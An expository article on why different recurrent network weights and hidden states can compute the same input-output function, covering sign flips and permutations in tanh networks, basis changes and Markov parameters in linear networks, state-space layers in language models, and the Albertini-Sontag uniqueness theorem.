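# Non-identifiability in recurrent neural networks: different weights and hidden states, same input-output function

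## What it means for two recurrent networks to compute the same function

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step, it combines the new input with the hidden state, a vector of numbers carried over from the previous step, to compute a new hidden state. The new hidden state determines the current output and is passed to the next step. Engineers fit recurrent networks to data for prediction and control, and neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks to model how a circuit of neurons might perform them.

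Two recurrent networks can have different weights and hidden states and still map every input sequence to the same output sequence. The weights are then non-identifiable, meaning that complete knowledge of the function does not determine them.

### The network and its input-output map

The basic network has two equations:

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + B uₜ + b)

yₜ = C hₜ

Here uₜ is the input at time step t, yₜ is the output, and hₜ is the hidden state, which has one entry for each of the network's n units. The matrix W holds the recurrent weights, which connect the units to one another across time. B holds the input weights, b is a constant bias vector, and C is the readout. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps each entry separately to a value between −1 and 1. It is also odd, meaning that tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), and much of what follows depends on this. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring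 and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained thousands of networks of this form on tasks from neuroscience.

The equations start from an initial state h₀, which is usually zero. Given h₀ and the weights, each input sequence produces exactly one sequence of hidden states, called the hidden-state trajectory, and one sequence of outputs. The input-output map F sends (u₁, …, uₖ) to (y₁, …, yₖ) for every length k. Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, use this definition with h₀ = 0 and count two networks as equivalent when their maps are equal, regardless of their hidden states.

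The smallest example has one unit, no bias and an initial hidden state of zero. Network 1 has recurrent weight 0.5, input weight 1 and readout weight 2. Network 2 has the same recurrent weight, but its input weight is −1 and its readout weight is −2. If the input is 1 and then 0, the hidden states in network 1 are tanh(1) = 0.762 and tanh(0.5 × 0.762) = 0.363. In network 2 they are tanh(−1) = −0.762 and tanh(0.5 × −0.762) = −0.363. Multiplying these states by the readout weights, 2 and −2, gives the same outputs for both networks.

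| Step | Input | Hidden state, network 1 | Hidden state, network 2 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.762 | −0.762 | 1.523 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.363 | −0.363 | 0.727 |

The two networks' outputs match on all inputs, not only these two. Suppose that at some step the hidden state of network 2 is the negative of the hidden state of network 1. At the next step, the input to tanh in network 2 is the negative of the input to tanh in network 1. Because tanh is odd, the new hidden states are also negatives of each other. Both networks start at zero, which is its own negative, so this relation holds at every step of every sequence. The two minus signs cancel in the readout, so the outputs are equal.

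The initial state has to follow the same rule. If both networks start at 0.5 and receive the input 0, network 1 outputs 0.490 and network 2 outputs −0.490. The outputs match if network 2 starts at −0.5 instead. In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, Albertini and Sontag therefore include the initial state along with the weights when they compare networks that start away from zero.

In a network with n units, the same sign change can be applied to each unit separately, and the units can also be reordered if their weights are reordered to match. Albertini and Sontag note that combining the two gives 2ⁿ × n! signed permutations. For ten units, that is about 3.7 billion versions of one network, and typically no two have the same weights.

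### What can differ while the outputs agree

Two networks can have different weights but identical hidden-state trajectories. For example, PyTorch's standard recurrent layer has two bias vectors, which it adds together before applying tanh. Adding 3 to an entry of one vector and subtracting 3 from the same entry of the other therefore leaves every hidden state unchanged. Similarly, a unit with no incoming weights and no bias stays at zero if it starts there, so its outgoing weights can take any value.

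The sign flip changes both the weights and the hidden-state trajectory. Reordering the units does too, though the same numbers appear in different places. Without tanh, the network is linear and many more changes preserve the function. *Exemplar-Free Continual Learning for State Space Models* (2025) states in a lemma that any invertible matrix can transform the hidden state without changing the outputs, as long as the weights change to match. For example, a linear one-unit network with input weight 2 and readout weight 1 computes the same function as one with input weight 1 and readout weight 2, but its hidden states are twice as large. With tanh, exchanging these weights changes the function. On the input 1, the network with input weight 2 and readout weight 1 outputs tanh(2) = 0.964, while network 1 outputs 1.523.

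Networks with different numbers of units can also have the same map. For example, adding units with no path to the output leaves the map unchanged. Albertini and Sontag describe the reverse operation, which obtains a smaller network with the same map by deleting the units that influence neither the readout nor any unit the readout depends on. Another way to add units is to replace the unit of network 1 with two copies, each with input weight 1 and readout weight 1. If the recurrent weights into each copy sum to 0.5, the copies always have equal values and the output is unchanged. The two recurrent weights into each copy can split the 0.5 in any way, so this larger network has a continuous range of weights for one function.

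For some activation functions, two units that are not copies of each other can replace a single unit. *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) gives the example of the clipped rectified linear unit, ρ(x) = min(1, max(0, x)), which satisfies ρ(x) = ½ρ(2x) + ½ρ(2x − 1). Each new unit can be replaced in the same way, and this can be repeated indefinitely.

A network without recurrence can have the same input-output behavior as a recurrent one at a chosen delay. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a recurrent network of four noisy binary units with a feed-forward chain, in which signals travel one way only. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both systems give the same output probabilities, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit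 identifies the system with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The paper also proves that for every recurrent network of this kind and any one chosen delay, some feed-forward network matches it at that delay. A match at one delay is a much weaker relation than the one between networks 1 and 2 above.

### Three grades of agreement

A claim that two networks compute the same function must specify the inputs on which they agree and how closely they agree. F(u)ₜ denotes the output at step t on the input sequence u.

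**Equivalent on all inputs.** The outputs are equal at every step of every sequence, of every length, over the stated input space:

F₁(u)ₜ = F₂(u)ₜ for all u and all t.

The input space here is normally all real numbers or all real vectors, including values far outside the training data. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) calls a change of weights that preserves the output for every input in this space a functional symmetry, and treats this as the strictest of several definitions in use. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) adopts the same definition and notes that each of the many weight settings that compute one function has its own hidden activations.

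**Equivalent on a restricted set.** Let S be a set of pairs, each consisting of an input sequence and a time step at which the output counts. The requirement is

F₁(u)ₜ = F₂(u)ₜ for all (u, t) in S,

with nothing said about the rest. Change the recurrent weight of network 1 from 0.5 to 0.9. On sequences of length one the outputs are exactly as before, because the initial state is zero and the recurrent weight has nothing to act on. On the sequence 1, 0 the second output is now 1.190 where it used to be 0.727. Restricting the values of the inputs has a similar effect. A network with input weight 2 and readout weight 1.580 agrees with network 1 (to three decimal places) on the single inputs −1, 0 and 1. On the input 0.5 their outputs are 1.203 and 0.924.

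**Approximately equivalent.** Choose a measure of difference d, a distribution D of input sequences and a tolerance ε. The requirement is

d_D(F₁, F₂) ≤ ε.

The measure d might be the squared difference between outputs, averaged over time steps and over sequences drawn from D, or the largest difference on any of them. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, uses a condition of this form to decide which parts of a trained network's recurrent matrix can be removed. In a 72-unit network trained to replay a sequence of eight symbols, setting one group of recurrent couplings to zero left replay accuracy at 1.00, while removing another group lowered it to 0.639. Accuracy here depends only on the signs of the outputs, so it can stay at 1.00 even if their values change. A claim that two networks compute the same function therefore has to specify d.

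Approximate equivalence also lacks the transitivity of both exact grades. Network X can match Y within the tolerance, and Y can match Z, even though X and Z differ by more than the tolerance. For example, three copies of network 1 with recurrent weights 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 give second outputs of 0.727, 0.740 and 0.753 on the sequence 1, 0. With ε = 0.02, the first copy matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third differ by 0.026. Approximate equivalence therefore does not divide networks into separate classes, and a long series of changes, each within the tolerance, can produce a different function.

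Equal performance is weaker than any of these. If the correct output is 0, a network that outputs 0.1 and a network that outputs −0.1 have the same squared error. Zhao and colleagues distinguish weight changes that preserve the function from those that preserve only the loss, which training is meant to minimise.

### Identifiability

Identifiability concerns the reverse direction, from the function back to the network. The definition that Vlačić and Bölcskei give for feed-forward networks carries over to recurrent ones. Take a class of networks, and a relation ~ that only ever links networks with the same input-output map. The class is identifiable up to ~ if, for any two of its members N₁ and N₂,

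F₁ = F₂ on all inputs implies N₁ ~ N₂.

Identifiability up to a relation ~ is informative only if ~ refers to the weights. If N₁ ~ N₂ meant only that the maps are equal, every class would be identifiable by definition, and we would learn nothing about the networks' internals. For tanh networks the natural relation is signed permutation, and Albertini and Sontag proved that typical networks without biases are identifiable up to exactly that relation. The definition specifies how any two sets of weights that produce the same map must be related, but it doesn't guarantee a method for finding them.

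Identifiability always depends on the class of networks considered. Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, show how it can fail with a single unit. If the readout weight is zero, the output is always zero and the input weight could be anything. If the activation function is linear, the input and readout weights affect the output only through their product. A uniqueness result has to exclude both cases. Allowing spare units also destroys uniqueness, as explained above. Narrowing the class can remove ambiguity. For example, requiring one-unit tanh networks to have a positive input weight excludes network 2 and removes the sign ambiguity, but this is a convention for writing the network down, and we learn nothing new about the hidden state from it.

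In rectified linear networks, which replace tanh with max(0, x), removing every spare unit does not guarantee that the function determines the weights, even up to reordering and rescaling units. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) studies the feed-forward case, where reordering units and rescaling them by positive factors never changes the function. It proves that whenever the input and hidden layers all have width at least two, there is an open region of weight settings in which the function determines the weights up to those changes. But it also constructs an open region in which no smaller sub-architecture could compute the same function, yet the weights can still vary continuously in ways other than rescaling without changing the function.

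The set of inputs matters as much as the class. Every network that matches a function on all inputs also matches it on any subset, and other networks may match it on the subset alone. So, as Vlačić and Bölcskei point out, restricting the inputs, for instance to a finite training sample, can increase the non-uniqueness but never reduce it. For example, the full map determines the recurrent weight of network 1, but the outputs on sequences of length one don't constrain it at all.

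This matters for interpreting hidden states. A researcher studying network 1 might label its unit as one that becomes positive after a positive input, but that label would be wrong for network 2. In both networks, the size of the hidden state falls from 0.762 to 0.363 when the input stops, but in a linear network, rescaling the hidden state could change these values without changing the output. Even when all of a single network's weights are known, more than one interpretation can fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a small feed-forward network to compute exclusive-or, enumerated the candidate explanations, and found many incompatible ones that passed the same tests perfectly. For recurrent networks, Maheswaranathan and Williams (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*,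 found that the geometry of hidden states can be highly sensitive to the choice of architecture. Huang and colleagues ask how far conclusions from a single trained network can be trusted when others reach the same training loss with different dynamics.

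## Linear recurrent networks: one function, a continuum of hidden states

Without tanh and the bias, the basic network becomes linear:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B uₜ

yₜ = C hₜ

The matrix A takes the place of W, and the network again starts at h₀ = 0. Any invertible matrix can transform the hidden state of a linear network, so one function has a continuum of hidden states. Control engineers worked out the theory in the 1960s. The theory now applies to the state-space layers of some language models, whose hidden states follow almost the same equations.

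### Changing the basis

Take any invertible matrix T and let h′ₜ = Thₜ be the new hidden state. Multiplying the first equation by T and replacing hₜ₋₁ with T⁻¹h′ₜ₋₁ gives

h′ₜ = TAT⁻¹ h′ₜ₋₁ + TB uₜ

yₜ = CT⁻¹ h′ₜ

Take a linear network with hidden state h, recurrent weights A, input weights B and readout C. For any invertible matrix T, replacing h with Th gives another linear network, with recurrent weights TAT⁻¹, input weights TB and readout CT⁻¹. If the first network starts at h₀ and the second at Th₀, their outputs are the same on every input sequence, because the T⁻¹ in the readout cancels the T in the hidden state. The same derivation works for a tanh network only if tanh(Tx) = T tanh(x) for every x, and the only invertible matrices that satisfy this are signed permutations.

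Consider two linear networks with two units each, again numbered 1 and 2.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, first row | (0.9, 0) | (0, 1) |
| A, second row | (0, 0.5) | (−0.45, 1.4) |
| B | (1, 1) | (2, 1.4) |
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

A single input of 1, followed by zeros, produces these hidden states:

| Step | Input | Hidden state, network 1 | Hidden state, network 2 | Output of both |
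|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1.4) | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | (0.9, 0.5) | (1.4, 1.06) | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0 | (0.81, 0.25) | (1.06, 0.854) | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0 | (0.729, 0.125) | (0.854, 0.719) | 0.854 |

In network 1 the units do not interact. Unit 1 keeps 90% of its value at each step and unit 2 keeps 50%, so a researcher would probably call them a slow memory and a fast memory. In network 2 the readout copies unit 1, so unit 1 equals the current output. The first row of A moves the value of unit 2 into unit 1 at the next step, so unit 2 equals the next output if no input arrives, and the same researcher might call it a prediction.

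The matrix T that turns network 1 into network 2 has rows (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5). Its inverse has rows (−1.25, 2.5) and (2.25, −2.5). Network 2 therefore also contains the slow memory, as −1.25 times its unit 1 plus 2.5 times its unit 2. At step 1 this is −2.5 + 3.5 = 1, the value of unit 1 in network 1. Network 1 also contains the prediction, as 0.9 times its unit 1 plus 0.5 times its unit 2.

Both hidden states thus contain all four quantities: the slow memory, the fast memory, the current output and the prediction. The assignment of a quantity to a single unit is an artefact of the basis. "Unit 2 predicts the next output" correctly describes network 2, but not every network that computes this function has a unit for prediction. Similarly, "unit 1 is the slow memory" can be true of one network and false of another that computes the same function.

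### Why only one change of basis connects them

Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives the output as a weighted sum of past inputs:

yₜ = CB uₜ + CAB uₜ₋₁ + CA²B uₜ₋₂ + … + CAᵗ⁻¹B u₁

The coefficients CB, CAB, CA²B and so on are the Markov parameters. They determine the function and can be read off from it, since they are the outputs that follow a single input of 1. In the example they are 0.9ᵏ + 0.5ᵏ for k = 0, 1, 2, …, which gives 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854, …. Two linear networks therefore produce the same outputs on all inputs exactly when their Markov parameters agree, and checking a finite number of them is enough.

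If two minimal networks have the same Markov parameters, some T connects them. In a minimal network, inputs can produce every hidden state, and no two distinct hidden states give the same outputs on all future inputs. For a linear network with n units, this means that two matrices must have rank n: R, with columns B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B, and O, with rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹. Control engineers call the condition on R controllability and the condition on O observability. Singh and Raman (2025), in *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models*, apply both conditions to linear approximations of recurrent networks with fixed random recurrent weights.

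The proof is short for one input and one output, because R and O are then square and invertible. Every entry of OR is a Markov parameter. In the example, the rows of OR are (2, 1.4) and (1.4, 1.06). Two networks with the same function have the same Markov parameters, so OR = O′R′, where the primes mark the second network. Let T = O′⁻¹O, which also equals R′R⁻¹.

- Since TR = R′, the first columns give TB = B′.
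- Since O′T = O, the first rows give C′T = C, so C′ = CT⁻¹.
- The entries of OAR are also Markov parameters, each one step later, so OAR = O′A′R′. This gives A′ = TAT⁻¹.

The matrix T that turns network 1 into network 2 is unique, because it must satisfy TR = R′ and R is invertible. In network 2, O′ is the identity matrix, so T equals the matrix O of network 1.

*Dimension reduction in recurrent networks by canonicalization* (Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2020) proves the corresponding result for input histories that reach back indefinitely. The proof constructs a map that sends the hidden state one network reaches after an input history to the state the other reaches after the same history. Two histories that lead to the same state in the first network also lead to the same future outputs, so they must lead to a single state in the second network if it is minimal. *Canonical Bayesian Linear System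 Identification* (Bryutkin, Levine and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to networks with Gaussian noise. Two such minimal networks give the same output probabilities for every input sequence exactly when an invertible matrix connects them, and that matrix also transforms the covariance of the noise in the hidden state.

A linear network with n hidden units, one input and one output has n² + 2n weights, but 2n numbers are enough to specify its function. With 100 units, the network has 10,200 weights, while its function has only 200 degrees of freedom. The remaining n² degrees of freedom are the entries of T. *Model Boundary Approximation Method as a Unifying Framework* (2019) gives the same difference of n² for any number of inputs and outputs, and attributes it to the choice of basis.

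Engineers often remove this freedom by agreeing on a canonical form, which fixes some of the weights in advance. Network 2 is in one such form, where the readout is always (1, 0) and the first row of A is always (0, 1). The other four weights specify the function. But Bryutkin and colleagues count eight canonical forms for systems with one input and one output, and each gives the units a different meaning. Their main example, the controller form, has the same recurrent matrix as network 2 but input weights (0, 1) and, for this function, readout (−1.4, 2). In that network, unit 1 holds the previous value of unit 2. So the function and the recurrent weights together do not determine the hidden states.

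We also cannot average over all the equivalent networks to find a typical one, because the set of invertible matrices is unbounded in a way that rules out a uniform probability distribution over it, as Bryutkin and colleagues point out.

### What every minimal version shares

All minimal versions of a function have the same number of units, the same Markov parameters and the same eigenvalues of A. An eigenvalue is the factor by which A stretches or shrinks a vector without turning it. In both example networks, the eigenvalues add up to 1.4 and multiply to 0.45, so they are 0.9 and 0.5. Singh and Raman interpret the size of an eigenvalue as the rate at which a memory decays, and the angle of a complex eigenvalue as the speed of an oscillation. In minimal linear networks with constant weights, the function determines both.

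The directions depend on the basis. The component that shrinks by a factor of 0.9 lies along (1, 0) in network 1 and along (1, 0.9) in network 2. Requiring A to be diagonal would again give the slow and fast memories one unit each, up to the units' order and scale, but this is another canonical form.

Angles between hidden states change too. After the single input in the table, the hidden states at steps 1 and 3 are 28 degrees apart in network 1 and 4 degrees apart in network 2.

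The variances of the hidden units depend on the basis, which can mislead principal component analysis. Suppose both networks receive independent random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The long-run variances of the units are 5.26 and 1.33 in network 1, and 10.23 and 6.23 in network 2. The correlation between the units is 0.69 in network 1 and 0.995 in network 2. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the hidden state varies most, and its first component accounts for 91% of the variance in network 1 and 99.8% in network 2. A researcher who counted dimensions by explained variance could conclude that network 2 has a one-dimensional hidden state, although no one-unit linear network computes its function. Another choice of T would make the two units uncorrelated and equally variable, so the hidden state would vary equally in every direction.

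A measure that combines the input and output sides avoids this problem. Singh and Raman define two matrices called Gramians. One gives the smallest sum of squared inputs that can produce a given hidden state, and the other gives the sum of squared outputs that follow from that state when no more input arrives. A change of basis alters both matrices but not the eigenvalues of their product. The square roots of these eigenvalues are the Hankel singular values, which Bryutkin and colleagues list among the invariants. The Hankel singular values are 5.98 and 0.62 in both example networks.

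### Adding units that do not affect the function

Linear networks can also contain spare units. Suppose network 1 gains a third unit with a self-connection of weight 0.99, no input weight and no connections from units 1 and 2. The unit has no effect if it starts at zero, but with an initial value of 1 and a readout weight of 5, it would add 4.95 to the first output.

Suppose instead that the third unit has an input weight of 3, but a readout weight of zero and no connections to units 1 and 2. With the random inputs described above, its variance is 452, so it dominates the hidden state. It also adds an eigenvalue of 0.99 to the original 0.9 and 0.5. Its response to an input takes about 69 steps to fall by half, compared with about 7 for the slowest component of the function. A researcher could correctly report that the hidden state retains information about the distant past, but the third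 unit's memory has no effect on the output.

Such a unit is easy to spot, but a change of basis can spread it over the whole network. After a suitable three-by-three matrix mixes the units, all three have input and readout weights, and none looks superfluous. The rank of O is still 2, so there is still one direction of the hidden state that never affects the output. Grigoryeva and Ortega prove that restricting the network to the hidden states that inputs can reach, then merging the states that have the same future outputs, always produces a minimal linear network with the same function.

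Engineers often summarize the Markov parameters in a formula called the transfer function, CB + CAB z⁻¹ + CA²B z⁻² + …, which is a ratio of two polynomials in z. For both example networks it equals z(2z − 1.4) / ((z − 0.9)(z − 0.5)). The superfluous unit contributes a factor of z − 0.99 to both the numerator and the denominator, and the two cancel. *An automatic system to detect equivalence between iterative algorithms* (2021) applies this theory to optimization algorithms. Computing the minimal versions of two algorithms can show that they are equivalent even if one has redundant state variables.

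Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a linear system that is both controllable and observable. The rest can still matter. For example, a unit that does not affect the output but has a recurrent weight of 1.1 grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps, while the network's output fades as usual. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed a series of inaccurate stability analyses on engineers' failure to account for every component of a system's response, and traced that failure to the limits of describing a system by its transfer function.

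### State-space layers in language models

Several recent language models contain layers with the same recurrence, except that the weights can change at every step:

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ uₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ + Dₜ uₜ

In Mamba, a well-known family of such models, the layer computes Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from the current input or a short window of recent ones, so it can retain some tokens (words or pieces of words) and forget others. Dₜ passes the input directly to the output, bypassing the hidden state. The output is no longer a linear function of the inputs, but each update is still linear in the hidden state. Replacing Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ with TAₜT⁻¹, TBₜ and CₜT⁻¹, for a fixed T, therefore preserves the function.

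The uniqueness theorem also has a version for systems whose weights change over time. *Balanced truncation for linear switched systems* (2013) considers systems that switch between several modes, each with its own A, B and C. If two minimal systems of this kind produce the same outputs for every input and mode sequence, the same matrix relates them in every mode.

Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, asks when one fixed basis makes every transition matrix Aₜ diagonal, for all inputs and steps. In such a basis, each coordinate of the hidden state evolves separately, as in network 1, and the layer avoids multiplying full matrices. The basis exists exactly when every transition matrix is diagonalizable and every two commute, meaning AₜAₛ = AₛAₜ.

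If the same basis makes A and A′ diagonal, they commute, because diagonal matrices commute and a change of basis preserves this. For the converse, suppose that A and A′ commute, and let v be an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ. Then A(A′v) = A′(Av) = λA′v. If only multiples of v have this eigenvalue, A′v must be a multiple of v, so v is also an eigenvector of A′. When all the eigenvalues of A are distinct, this is true of every eigenvector of A, so the basis that makes A diagonal also makes A′ diagonal. Repeated eigenvalues need a longer argument.

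The recurrent matrices of networks 1 and 2 show how the condition can fail. A layer could apply the first matrix for one token and the second for another. Each matrix is diagonal in some basis, and both have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. But they do not commute, so no single basis makes both diagonal. From the hidden state (1, 0), applying the first and then the second gives (0, −0.405), while the opposite order gives (0, −0.225).

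By this criterion, Rochau classifies Mamba 1 and Mamba 2 as having a diagonal form. Mamba 3, which rotates pairs of coordinates, also has one if the basis can contain complex numbers. S4, an earlier design with constant transitions, has one whenever its learned transition is diagonalizable. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 do not have one for typical weights. DeltaNet's transitions have the form I − βkkᵀ, where k is a vector computed from the input, and two such transitions generally do not commute unless their k vectors are parallel or perpendicular.

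A diagonal transition matrix does not always determine a unique basis. In Mamba 2, the transition multiplies all the coordinates of a subsystem's state by the same number, so TAₜT⁻¹ = Aₜ for every invertible T, and the transition looks the same in every basis of that state. If the layer computes Bₜ and Cₜ with plain linear maps, those maps can absorb T, so training could reach all of these equivalent versions. A nonlinear function applied to each coordinate of Bₜ and Cₜ would generally prevent this.

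Having a diagonal form in a fixed basis is a much stronger property than having the same outputs as some diagonal layer. With a fixed basis, the same matrix connects the two hidden states at every step, and the new weights depend on the same window of inputs as the old ones. Equal outputs guarantee neither. To show this, Rochau lets the basis change with the prefix, the part of the input sequence read so far. If h̃ₜ = Qₜ⁻¹hₜ, the new transition is Qₜ⁻¹AₜQₜ₋₁. Now let Qₜ be the product of all the transitions so far, AₜAₜ₋₁…A₁, and assume that each is invertible. Since Qₜ = AₜQₜ₋₁, the new transition is the identity matrix, and the layer becomes

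h̃ₜ = h̃ₜ₋₁ + Qₜ⁻¹Bₜ uₜ

yₜ = CₜQₜ h̃ₜ + Dₜ uₜ

The outputs are unchanged, but the hidden state now only accumulates. All the forgetting happens in the input and readout weights, which contain Qₜ and may therefore depend on the whole prefix. Even DeltaNet has such an equivalent when its transitions are invertible. Rochau concludes that if the weights may depend on the whole prefix, non-commuting transitions alone do not let a layer compute more functions than a diagonal layer can.

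In network 1 the transitions are constant, so Qₜ is diagonal with entries 0.9ᵗ and 0.5ᵗ. After a single input of 1 at the first step, the new hidden state is (1.111, 2) and never changes. The readout weights shrink at each step, from (0.9, 0.5) to (0.81, 0.25) and onward, so the first two outputs are still 2 and 1.4. Both eigenvalues of the transition are now 1, so 0.9 and 0.5 are invariant only among versions with constant weights. The new version is also impractical for long sequences, because the input weight of the second unit reaches about 10³⁰ by step 100.

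A milder form of the same construction is used in practice. In Rochau's example, the hidden state is one complex number. Each token x rotates it by the angle x, the layer then adds 1, and the output is the real part. Four tokens of 90 degrees give the hidden states 1, 1 + i, i and 0, and the outputs 1, 1, 0 and 0. An equivalent version leaves its hidden state unrotated and instead rotates each added 1 backwards by the total angle so far. The readout then rotates the hidden state forwards by the same total before taking the real part. The hidden states are now −i, −1 − i, −1 and 0, with the same outputs. The original weights depend only on the current token, while those in the equivalent version depend on every token so far through the total angle. According to Rochau, the code that runs Mamba 3 on graphics processors uses this second version. A researcher who recorded the hidden state inside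 that code would see no rotation, although the layer's defining equations contain one.

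## Nonlinear networks: when the function fixes the weights

Adding tanh to a linear network usually removes the continuum of equivalent hidden states and leaves only the signed permutations. Albertini and Sontag proved this in 1993 for discrete-time networks without biases:

hₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + B uₜ), with h₀ = 0

yₜ = C hₜ

### The theorem

The activation function σ must be odd and infinitely differentiable, with a nonzero slope and infinitely many nonzero derivatives at zero. Its slope must also approach zero for large inputs. Tanh meets these requirements, but a polynomial does not, because its derivatives are all zero from some order on. The weights must meet three conditions:

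- Every unit has a nonzero input weight, and no two units have input weights that are all equal or all opposite.
- Every unit has a nonzero readout weight to at least one output.
- W and B are controllable, as in the linear theory: the columns of B, WB, …, Wⁿ⁻¹B span the whole n-dimensional space.

Two networks that meet these conditions have the same input-output map exactly when they have the same number of units and W′ = TWT⁻¹, B′ = TB and C′ = CT⁻¹ for some signed permutation T.

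A network with n units therefore has exactly 2ⁿ × n! versions in this class, or 3,840 for n = 5. They all have different weights, because every signed permutation except the identity changes B. The conditions fail only when the weights satisfy certain polynomial equations, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet the conditions with probability 1.

The full theorem also covers networks in which each unit adds a fixed multiple of its own previous value to its new one. The theorem requires the slope to approach zero so that this multiple can be distinguished from the recurrent weights.

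In *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, Albertini and Sontag prove the corresponding result for continuous time. They also show that if the activation function is not odd, the weights can change without changing the network's function only by reordering the units, which gives 120 equivalent versions of a five-unit network. They conclude that, unlike in linear networks, no canonical form can reduce the number of weights. For a typical tanh network with 100 units, one input and one output, specifying the function takes all 10,200 weights, whereas 200 parameters are enough for a linear network of the same size.

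### Why tanh rules out a general change of basis

The two linear networks from the previous section compute the same function, but they no longer do when tanh is applied to their hidden units. After a single input u, network 1 then outputs 2 tanh(u) and network 2 outputs tanh(2u). Both are close to 2u when u is small, but their cubic terms are −2u³/3 and −8u³/3. Albertini and Sontag show that if two nonlinear networks compute the same function, they still do after σ is replaced by its linear approximation at zero. This example shows that the converse is false.

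As noted earlier, T can change the basis of a tanh network only if tanh(Tx) = T tanh(x) for every x, which restricts it to signed permutations. To see why, take one row of T, with entries t₁, …, tₙ. The condition for this row is

tanh(t₁x₁ + … + tₙxₙ) = t₁ tanh(x₁) + … + tₙ tanh(xₙ).

If x₁ grows without limit while the other x's stay at zero, the left side approaches 1, −1 or 0 and the right side approaches t₁. The same argument applies to every entry of T, so each is 1, −1 or 0. If a row had two nonzero entries, large values of the corresponding x's with suitable signs would bring the right side close to 2, but the left side cannot exceed 1. Each row therefore has at most one nonzero entry, and an invertible T must be a signed permutation.

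This argument rules out other linear changes of basis, but a nonlinear map might still relate the two networks' hidden states. Albertini and Sontag point out that general nonlinear system theory guarantees only that, under suitable conditions, the states are related by a smooth, invertible map. Their proof avoids this problem by using only the outputs.

### The proof

For simplicity, take one input and one output. Unit i has input weight bᵢ and readout weight cᵢ, and primes mark the second network. Starting from zero, the first outputs agree for every input u:

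c₁ tanh(b₁u) + … + cₙ tanh(bₙu) = c′₁ tanh(b′₁u) + … + c′ₘ tanh(b′ₘu).

The proof relies on tanh curves with nonzero input weights of different sizes being linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero everywhere only if all the coefficients are zero. Suppose that k₁ tanh(b₁u) + … + kₙ tanh(bₙu) is zero for every u. Since tanh is odd, we can take all the b's to be positive. The coefficient of each power of u must be zero, so k₁b₁^q + … + kₙbₙ^q = 0 for every odd q. If we divide by the q-th power of the largest b and let q grow, all the other terms shrink to zero, so the coefficient of the largest b must be zero. Removing that term and repeating the argument shows that the other coefficients are zero too.

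If no unit in the second network had an input weight of size |b₁|, then with all the terms on one side of the equation, nothing could cancel c₁ tanh(b₁u), and c₁ would have to be zero. But every unit has a nonzero readout weight. So each unit has exactly one counterpart in the other network, with the same input and readout weights or with both signs reversed, and the networks have the same number of units. For example, if the first output is 3 tanh(u) − tanh(2u), there are two units, one with input weight 1 and readout weight 3, and the other with input weight 2 and readout weight −1, up to order and sign.

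After a signed permutation, the two networks have the same B and C. To find W, apply a small input ε at the first step, then zeros, and finally an input u at step k. Near zero, tanh(x) is approximately x, so the hidden state just before step k is approximately ε Wᵏ⁻²B. At step k, the input u determines the slope of tanh at each unit, and this slope multiplies the effect of the earlier input. Per unit of ε, that input changes the output by

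c₁ tanh′(b₁u) v₁ + … + cₙ tanh′(bₙu) vₙ, where v = Wᵏ⁻¹B.

The slopes are linearly independent as functions of u, so varying u separates the terms. For example, with input weights 1 and 2, both slopes are 1 at u = 0, but 0.420 and 0.071 at u = 1. Measuring at both values of u gives two equations for the two unknowns c₁v₁ and c₂v₂. In a linear network the slopes are always 1, so the experiment gives only the sum CWᵏ⁻¹B, which is a Markov parameter.

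Since the readout weights are known, this gives the vectors WB, W²B, W³B and so on. W maps each vector in the sequence B, WB, W²B, ... to the next. By controllability, these vectors span the whole space, so knowing where W sends them determines W.

### Biases and a shorter argument

A stronger independence property extends the result to networks with biases. Albertini and Dai Pra, in *Recurrent Neural Networks*, call an activation function admissible if the constant 1 and the curves σ(aᵢ + bᵢu) are linearly independent whenever the b's are nonzero and no two pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ) are equal or opposite. They use complex inputs to prove that tanh is admissible. Since tanh(x) becomes infinite at x = iπ/2, tanh(a + bu) becomes infinite at u = (iπ/2 − a)/b. In a weighted sum that equals zero, the term with the largest b grows without limit near this point while the others stay finite, so its coefficient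 must be zero. The same argument then applies to the remaining terms.

With this property, two time steps are enough to determine all the weights. As before, the first output determines the input weights, biases and readout weights, up to a signed permutation that also changes the signs of the biases. Next, fix the first input and vary the second, v. The second output is a sum of terms

cᵢ tanh(bᵢv + biasᵢ + (Wh₁)ᵢ).

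If two networks had different values of (Wh₁)ᵢ, their curves for unit i would be linearly independent, and their outputs could not agree for every v. So the networks have the same Wh₁. As the first input varies, the vectors h₁ span the whole space, again by linear independence, so the networks also have the same W.

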